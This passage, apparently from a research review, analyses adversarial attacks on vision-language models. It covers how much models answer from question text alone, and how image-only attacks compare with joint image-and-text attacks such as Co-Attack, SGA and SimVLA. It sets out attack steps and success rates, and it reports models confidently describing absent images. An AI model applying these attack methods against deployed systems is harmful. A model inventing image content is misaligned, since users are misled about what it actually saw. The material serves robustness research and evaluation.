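The share can also be negative. If the attack in the middle row had lowered accuracy to 40%, $R$ would be −33%, and the model would have done better with no image. The strongest whole-model attacks make $R$ negative for LLaVA by reducing its VQA v2 score to zero.

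$R$ is a net figure, because an altered image may still help with some questions while spoiling others that the model could have answered from the text, and the two effects partly cancel. The ratio is also unstable when $C$ and $N$ are close, because a one-point error in any score can change it a lot.

A model's accuracy without the image depends on how the researcher withholds it. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both with the image silently left out and with a prompt that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The warning lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. Users of an attacked model don't tell it to ignore the picture, so the silent version is the better baseline for attack studies. Some models won't run without an image, so researchers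 give them a plain gray one.

### How much models can answer without images

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Three covered general subjects and video, and three covered radiology, microscopy and expert medical questions. Each model answered every question with the images and again without them, using the same prompt. The researchers defined a mirage score for each pair of model and benchmark:

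$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}\times 100\%$$

Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. The researchers report that in every pair tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%.

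Other figures in the paper don't fully support this claim. For a later experiment, the researchers list how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro got 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions right without images, or 32%, compared with 69% with images, which gives a mirage score of 47%. Its mirage score on the expert medical questions was 49%. The other seven pairs of model and benchmark scored between 55% and 75%, so the general finding holds, but "every pair" may be an overstatement.

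The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions without the image and scores 80% with it would have a mirage score of 62.5%. GPT-5.1's mirage score on the expert medical questions, which have five options, was 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both accuracies lowers this to 52%, which is still substantial.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ran a similar test with five newer or larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least one of the five answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. The researchers warn that this count is not very informative for multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 61% of them, but five models guessing at random would have reached 70%. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions that don't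 call for a yes or no, and at least one model was right on 17.5% of those.

The average gain from the image is more informative. It ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. The table shows six of the ten subject areas, with accuracy in percent.

| Questions about | Without the image | With the image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents (DocVQA) | 12 | 89 | 77 |
| Writing in photographs (TextVQA) | 9 | 84 | 75 |
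| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31 | 67 | 36 |
| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61 | 74 | 13 |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| Expert medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 41 | 43 | 1 |

An attack that removed all useful content from the images would barely change the average score in the last two rows, unless it also added convincing false content. In the first two rows, it would reduce the score to almost nothing.

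How much the images raise a score depends on the model as well as the questions. Ahmed and colleagues limited most answers to 128 tokens, which cut off longer reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, which reasoned at length in the *Mirage* study, gained 40 points from the images on the same expert medical benchmark. A no-image score from one model or test procedure is therefore only a rough guide to the score from another.

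Other studies show similar differences between subjects. *DISSECT* (2026) found that 18 models given only the text kept an average of 68% of their full score in biology but only 37% in chemistry, where many questions are about molecular diagrams. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without images and 57–94% with them.

### What this means for the earlier scores

The abstract by Cui and colleagues describes "remarkable resilience" on ScienceQA, where the chat models' performance fell by 8.10% and the vision encoders' by 99.73%. But the chat models' drop may be small because they can answer most of the questions without the image. According to *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, LLaVA-1.5-13B scores 72.2% on ScienceQA with images and 66.5% without them, a relative drop of only about 8%.

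Cui and colleagues measured 71.6% on clean images and 68.8% under the normal PGD attack. With 66.5% as the no-image accuracy,

$$R=\frac{68.8-66.5}{71.6-66.5}=\frac{2.3}{5.1}\approx 45\%$$

Under the normal attack, the model kept 96% of its score but less than half of the accuracy that the image added. Under the strong attack, it scored 64.8%, which is below the no-image accuracy. These figures are approximate because the scores come from two studies. If the no-image accuracy were one point higher, the share of the image's contribution that survived the normal attack would be 31%, and if it were one point lower, the share would be 54%.

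ScienceQA is an especially poor test of whether a model can still use an attacked image. For 57.2% of its questions, at least six of eight language models answered correctly without images. *JourneyBench* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, given only the text, scored 83.9% on ScienceQA but 16.6% on *JourneyBench*'s multimodal reasoning questions.

VQA v2 provides better evidence because its creators designed it to make answers harder to guess from the question alone, which is partly why Xu and colleagues chose it to test PDA. But *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), which introduced the dataset, found that models given only the question scored 41% to 43%. The table applies the 43% figure to the PGD results from Cui and colleagues.

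| Model | Clean score kept, normal attack | Image's contribution kept, normal attack | Image's contribution kept, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 82% | 60% | 23% |
| BLIP-2 | 76% | 32% | −2% |
| InstructBLIP | 74% | 40% | −1% |

The percentages are estimates, because the chat models' own no-image scores could differ from this 2016 baseline. They suggest that much of the useful image content survived the normal attack, especially in LLaVA. Under the strong attack, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP did about as well as a model given only the question, even though they kept 63% and 56% of their clean scores.

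The clearest sign of a model ignoring its image comes from the experiment in which the prompt described the correct object. BLIP-2 scored 97.7% on clean images, 87.3% under normal APGD and 98.4% under strong APGD. InstructBLIP followed the same pattern, with 88.9%, 68.7% and 89.2%. A stronger attack should not make a model more accurate if the model is still using the image.

Cui and colleagues conjecture that the strong attack was so effective on the encoder that both models relied solely on the description. Without the description, BLIP-2 scored only 2.4% under this attack, so the correct answers it gave with the description must have come almost entirely from the text. The normal attack may have done more harm because it left features that the language model could still interpret as a different object. LLaVA looked the least robust in this test. It gained much less from the description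 under the strong attack, apparently because the corrupted image still influenced its answers.

### When the text contains the answer but the model still uses the image

A model with a high no-image score can answer from the text, but it may not do so when it also receives an image. The whole-model attack by Wang, Han and colleagues made LLaVA fail almost every ScienceQA question, although many were probably answerable from the text.

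Ahmed and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why training may not teach a model to use the image. For a question $Q$, image $V$ and answer $A$, they compare the lowest possible training loss of a model that ignores the image with that of a model that uses it:

$$L_{\text{text only}}-L_{\text{text and image}}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty about the answer, and $I(A;V\mid Q)$ is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the training questions are easy to answer from their wording, this quantity is small, and a model can ignore the image and do almost as well. The result doesn't show which solution a real model learns.

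In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside two models that had received the image. They labeled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They trained simple classifiers to recognize these answers from the model's internal activations, using pairs of examples with the same image and slightly reworded questions. On the three benchmarks combined, the classifiers were right 72% of the time for one model and 61% for the other. A classifier that used only the words of the answer was right 65% and 52% of the time, respectively.

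This is modest evidence that the internal signal contains information beyond the wording. Classifiers that used the difference between activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 92% and 77%. But the researchers created the labels by comparing answers with and without the image, so this result is partly circular. Matching answers also don't prove that the model ignored the image, because the image and the text may independently support the same answer.

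An attack study could instead select individual questions, reporting accuracy under attack only on those the model gets wrong without the image, an approach *HumanVQA* used to check its own results. This removes most of the credit for answering from the text, but it also changes the mix of questions. When Asadi and colleagues discarded every microscopy question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Guessing among five options would score 20%, so the remaining questions probably included many whose wording suggested a wrong answer.

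### When relying on the text is useful

Defenders of clean text can reply that a model should fall back on it when the image is corrupted. If the text of a science question contains all the facts needed to answer it, a student benefits from a correct answer whether or not the model used the picture. A high score under attack then reflects a useful ability, though it isn't evidence that the model can interpret altered images.

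The reply is sound when the text is true and the task doesn't depend on the picture, but not when the image is meant to check or add to the text. A patient's history may suggest the most common diagnosis, but a doctor orders an X-ray to find out whether this patient has something else. A model that answers from the history could be right in most cases and still miss those that needed the X-ray.

Users also need to know when a model has stopped using the image, but current models often don't indicate this. Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they had not supplied, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it often named serious conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models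 blank or unrelated images with ordinary questions. The models answered 76% to 100% of the time instead of rejecting the image.

Training can make models more likely to decline when an image doesn't support an answer. Ahmed and colleagues showed models each training question with its correct image, a blank one and two kinds of wrong image, and taught them to answer only when shown the correct image. Across ten base models, some trained more than once, the rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the training also made models sometimes refuse valid images. One model did so in 3.5% to 25% of cases, depending on the random seed used in training.

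Such training might help against an untargeted attack that leaves the image unrecognizable, because the model could report that the image is unusable before answering from the text. It would probably help less against a targeted attack that makes the image resemble a plausible but false scene. Wrong images from the same subject area as the question pose a similar problem, and the remaining unsupported answers were concentrated on them. An ordinary accuracy score would count a refusal as an error, so a model that correctly rejected an altered image could look less robust than one that guessed from the question.

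## What changes when the attacker may alter the text as well

If clean text protects a model, an attacker who can corrupt the text too should do much more damage. Comparing an image-only attack with a joint attack, which changes both inputs, therefore gives an estimate of what the clean text was worth. Let $F_I$, $F_T$ and $F_{IT}$ be the shares of originally correct answers that become wrong when the attacker changes the image, the text or both. The gap is

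$$G=F_{IT}-F_I$$

A large gap doesn't prove that the clean text was protecting the model from the altered image, because the altered text might do the same damage alongside an ordinary image. If the two attacks had independent effects, the joint attack would succeed at a rate of

$$1-(1-F_I)(1-F_T)$$

A joint rate well above this baseline suggests that clean text had kept some answers correct after the image attack weakened them. The baseline is rough because some examples are easier to attack through both the image and the text.

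A small gap between image-only attacks and attacks that also change the text can be misleading too, because attackers can adjust every pixel but usually change only a word or a few characters of the text. Such a weak text attack adds little even when the text matters. The gap can also look too large when a new word changes the meaning of the text. The correct answer may then change as well, and a model that responds correctly to the new text is counted as fooled.

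### Memes whose meaning depends on both inputs

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (November 2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues attacked six classifiers that use a meme's image and text to judge whether it is hateful. They describe these models as heavily dependent on text, so clean text should help protect them.

The image attacks used PGD with a budget of 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25/255. The text attacks inserted typos and emojis, split words, or replaced letters with unusual characters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each attack flipped.

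| What the attacker has | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 98 or 24, depending on the model type | 25–30 |
| The training data, but not the model | 44 | 16–19 |
| The public object detector that some models use | 45 | – |
| Public image classifiers | 12–17 | – |
| No expertise, only random changes | 5–8 | 9–15 |

The 98% figure is for three models that train their own image network. The other three use a public object detector with a step that gradients can't pass through. The researchers' workaround flipped only 24% of answers, a figure they call a lower bound.

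Even random changes that made the text unreadable flipped only 25–30% of correct answers. Image attacks did more damage partly because the dataset includes pairs of memes, one hateful and one harmless, with the same words but different pictures. The attack on the object detector exploited this by giving a meme's picture the features of its counterpart's. The clean words fit both labels, so the models could not use them to detect the change. The models were also right on only 59% to 63% of memes before any attack, so many of their correct answers were probably close to the decision threshold.

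How a model combined image and text made little difference to image-only attacks, but it may matter more for joint attacks. An attacker with access only to the training data, altering both image and text, flipped 73% of correct answers on the most affected model and 67% on the second most affected. If the image and text attacks had worked independently, the joint rate would have been about 54%, based on the average rates for the separate attacks. Evtimov and colleagues say that neither model stood out when they attacked only one input, so the clean text probably did protect some answers from this attacker.

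When the attacker has full access to the first three models, image-only attacks flip 98% of correct answers despite the clean text. Altering the text as well can therefore raise that rate by at most two percentage points.

### When the two changes cancel out

Changing both inputs can do less damage than changing the image alone. Suppose a caption mentions a dog, the image attack makes the dog resemble a cat, and the text attack replaces "dog" with "cat". Either change alone would create a mismatch between the image and the caption, but with both changes they match again.

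Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, explained this geometrically. They studied CLIP and two models, ALBEF and TCL, that also merge the image and text vectors into a joint vector. If the image attack moves the joint vector by a distance $a$ and the text attack moves it by $b$, the combined movement is

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2+2ab\cos\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the angle between the two movements. When $a$ and $b$ are equal and the angle exceeds 120 degrees, the joint attack moves the vector less than either attack alone. In CLIP, the image and text vectors must move apart, so turning both in the same direction achieves little.

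Co-Attack, the researchers' own method, coordinates the changes. It first replaces one word, choosing among substitutes that a language model suggests, and then fits the image perturbation to the new text. For ALBEF and TCL, the image search maximizes

$$D\big(m(x+\delta,t'),\,m(x,t')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(m(x+\delta,t'),\,m(x,t)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the joint vector, $t$ the original text, $t'$ the altered text, and $D$ a measure of difference. The first term increases with the damage from the image change, and the second, with weight $\alpha=3$, increases with distance from the original pair. The angles between the movements ranged from 0 to 180 degrees when the researchers computed the attacks separately, but most were below 90 degrees with Co-Attack.

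The table gives attack success rates in percent for an image budget of 2/255 and one changed word. In visual entailment, the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In every test pair, the image supported the sentence. The retrieval rows show how often the attack kept a correct caption from ranking first for a Flickr30k photograph.

| Task and model | Image only | Both, computed separately | Co-Attack |
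|---|---|---|---|
| Visual entailment, ALBEF | 77.3 | 70.6 | 79.3 |
| Visual entailment, TCL | 72.5 | 66.5 | 76.4 |
| Caption retrieval, ALBEF | 66.1 | 65.7 | 70.6 |
| Caption retrieval, CLIP | 56.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |

In visual entailment, attacking the image and text together without coordination succeeded less often than attacking the image alone, and coordinating the two attacks raised success only two to four points above the image-only attack. The clean sentence therefore gave little protection. Like a caption in retrieval, it is a claim the model has to check against the image, so it gives the model no evidence of what the image shows.

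The gap between changing only the image and changing both inputs also depends on how good the image attack is. In an earlier test on ALBEF, Zhang and colleagues targeted the joint vector instead of the model's answer. Their attack succeeded 42.3% of the time when they changed only the image and 52.7% when they also changed a word. Targeting the answer directly raised image-only success to 77.3%, a gain of 35 points, compared with about ten from changing a word.

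A stronger optimizer also raised image-only success against ALBEF in caption retrieval to 70.2%, nearly matching Co-Attack. Against CLIP, image-only success reached only 58.9%, 15 points below Co-Attack.

### Retrieval with and without access to the model

The contribution of the text changes when the attacker can't compute the attack on the target model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, found that about half of transferred attacks that failed did so because the altered image still matched another of its captions. Their method, SGA, tries to prevent this in three steps:

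1. Replace one word in each of the photograph's roughly five captions to move the caption away from the image.
2. Compute one image perturbation that moves the photograph, at five different sizes, away from all the altered captions.
3. Choose the word replacement again, this time to move the caption away from the altered image.

The researchers tested each type of change separately and computed every attack on ALBEF. The table shows attack success rates on caption retrieval, in percent. The last column gives the rate expected if text and image changes had independent effects, calculated from the text-only and image-only rates.

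| Attack and target | Text only | Image only | Both | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks, ALBEF | 11.6 | 52.5 | 65.7 | 58 |
| SGA, ALBEF | 13.0 | 90.8 | 97.2 | 92 |
| Simple attacks, TCL | 12.6 | 3.1 | 17.6 | 15 |
| SGA, TCL | 12.6 | 21.2 | 45.4 | 31 |
| Simple attacks, CLIP | 29.3 | 9.0 | 31.2 | 36 |
| SGA, CLIP | 27.2 | 10.9 | 33.4 | 35 |

When the attacker has full access to ALBEF, altering the image alone causes most of the damage. SGA's image-only attack leaves 9% of the correct matches intact, and the joint attack removes about 70% of those. The clean captions therefore protected only about 6% of the originally correct matches.

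When the attack transfers to CLIP, most of its effect comes from the altered text. Changing both inputs is over 20 points more effective than changing only the image, but changing only the text is nearly as effective as changing both. Changing the image therefore adds little even when the caption is altered too, so the gap is not evidence that clean captions protect CLIP from altered images.

The best evidence of protection is the transfer to TCL, which has the same design as ALBEF but different training. There, SGA's joint attack succeeds 14 percentage points more often than it would if the image and text changes had independent effects. This is likely because many altered images weaken the match with the text but don't break it until a word is changed too. Lu and colleagues also fitted the two changes to each other, which may account for part of the excess.

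*Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026) reports a similar breakdown for attacks computed on CLIP and used against TCL. The full attack succeeded 33.8% of the time in caption retrieval and 53.0% in image retrieval. These rates fell to 13.9% and 18.7% without the text attack, but only to 20.1% and 40.4% without the image attack. The full attack's rates are both within three points of what would be expected if the image and text attacks acted independently, so most of the gap between the full attack and the image-only attack again comes from damage that the new words do by themselves.

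### One word against many pixels

Word substitutions chosen using ALBEF harmed CLIP about as much as those chosen using CLIP (29.3% against 28.3%). Word changes probably transfer well because they alter something every model processes, whereas a pixel perturbation exploits details of a particular encoder.

*On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SimVLA, an attack that makes more effective use of the text. SimVLA replaces the word whose removal takes the caption furthest from the image, whereas earlier attacks chose which word to replace using the text alone. It also leaves out the word least related to the image when computing the perturbation, and it skips SGA's third step.

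For attacks computed on ALBEF and used against CLIP, these changes and a better image optimizer raised their success rate on caption retrieval from SGA's 32.4% to 52.5%. SimVLA reached only 41.6% with the old way of choosing the word.

Changing more words also greatly increased this transferred attack's success rate. With the image budget fixed at 2/255, changing a second word raised it from 52.5% to 69.3%, and changing five words raised it to 93.9%. Raising the image budget eightfold to 16/255 with only one word changed gave 72.2%, slightly more than changing the second word did.

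Much of this damage may come from losing accurate information. Ren and colleagues tested defenses in which the defender knows which word the attacker changed and either deletes it or replaces it with a random string. These lowered SGA's success rate only from 32.4% to between 27.9% and 30.3%. Neither defense restores the original word, and without it the caption may no longer identify the photograph.

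Further changes to the text don't always help the attacker. Dropping SGA's second round of word replacement raised its success against CLIP from 32.4% to 35.7%, apparently because the extra round fitted the attack too closely to ALBEF. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) also recommends against repeatedly changing the text. Its two-stage design raised one attack's success at caption retrieval from 64.9% to 74.7% but lowered another's from 53.5% to 52.6%.

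### Joint attacks on chat models

Ren and colleagues also showed their altered pairs to GPT models and asked whether the text described the image. They told the models to ignore small differences and report a mismatch only when a main object or key attribute was clearly absent or contradicted. The success rate is the percentage of pairs for which the model reported a mismatch.

| Model | SGA | SimVLA |
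|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 32.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.0 | 45.2 |

The researchers interpret the lower rates for the GPT-5 series as greater robustness, but if the attack changes "dog" to "cat", "mismatch" is the correct answer. The original and replacement words had an average similarity of 0.95 in a vector comparison, but words with different meanings can score highly, as with BERTScore. GPT-5-nano also had the lowest rate, below the larger GPT-5-mini and the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which would be odd if every "mismatch" answer were an error.

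The study gives no results for these models on unaltered pairs or with only one input changed, so it can't show how much difference altering both makes. The altered words probably account for most of the attack's success, because the image budget was only 2/255, and transfer attacks with clean prompts had limited success against commercial models even at 4/255.

*Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (Fang, Fang and Wang, 2026) compares changing the image, the text, or both in attacks on LLaVA. The attack tries to make the model answer "I am sorry" whatever the task. The output's average similarity to this sentence was 0.693 when only the image was changed, 0.681 when only the text was changed, and 0.872 when both were. On general questions about images, changing only the image gave a similarity of 0.438, below the 0.472 for clean inputs, while changing both gave 0.854.

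These figures are weak evidence that clean questions protect LLaVA well. The attack changes the prompt's vectors directly, which someone typing a prompt can't do. The image attack was weak because it used one perturbation for all images and worked only from the model's outputs. The new method also beats one of its rivals by exactly 0.050 on task after task in the main comparison, which is unlikely in real measurements.

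Stronger attacks, which target the whole model, have already reduced LLaVA's score on the VQA v2 visual question answering benchmark to zero without changing the question, so changing it as well could not lower the score further. Changing the text might still make attacks transferred to commercial models more effective. Measuring that effect would require replacement words that keep the question's meaning, along with separate tests of the image and text changes.
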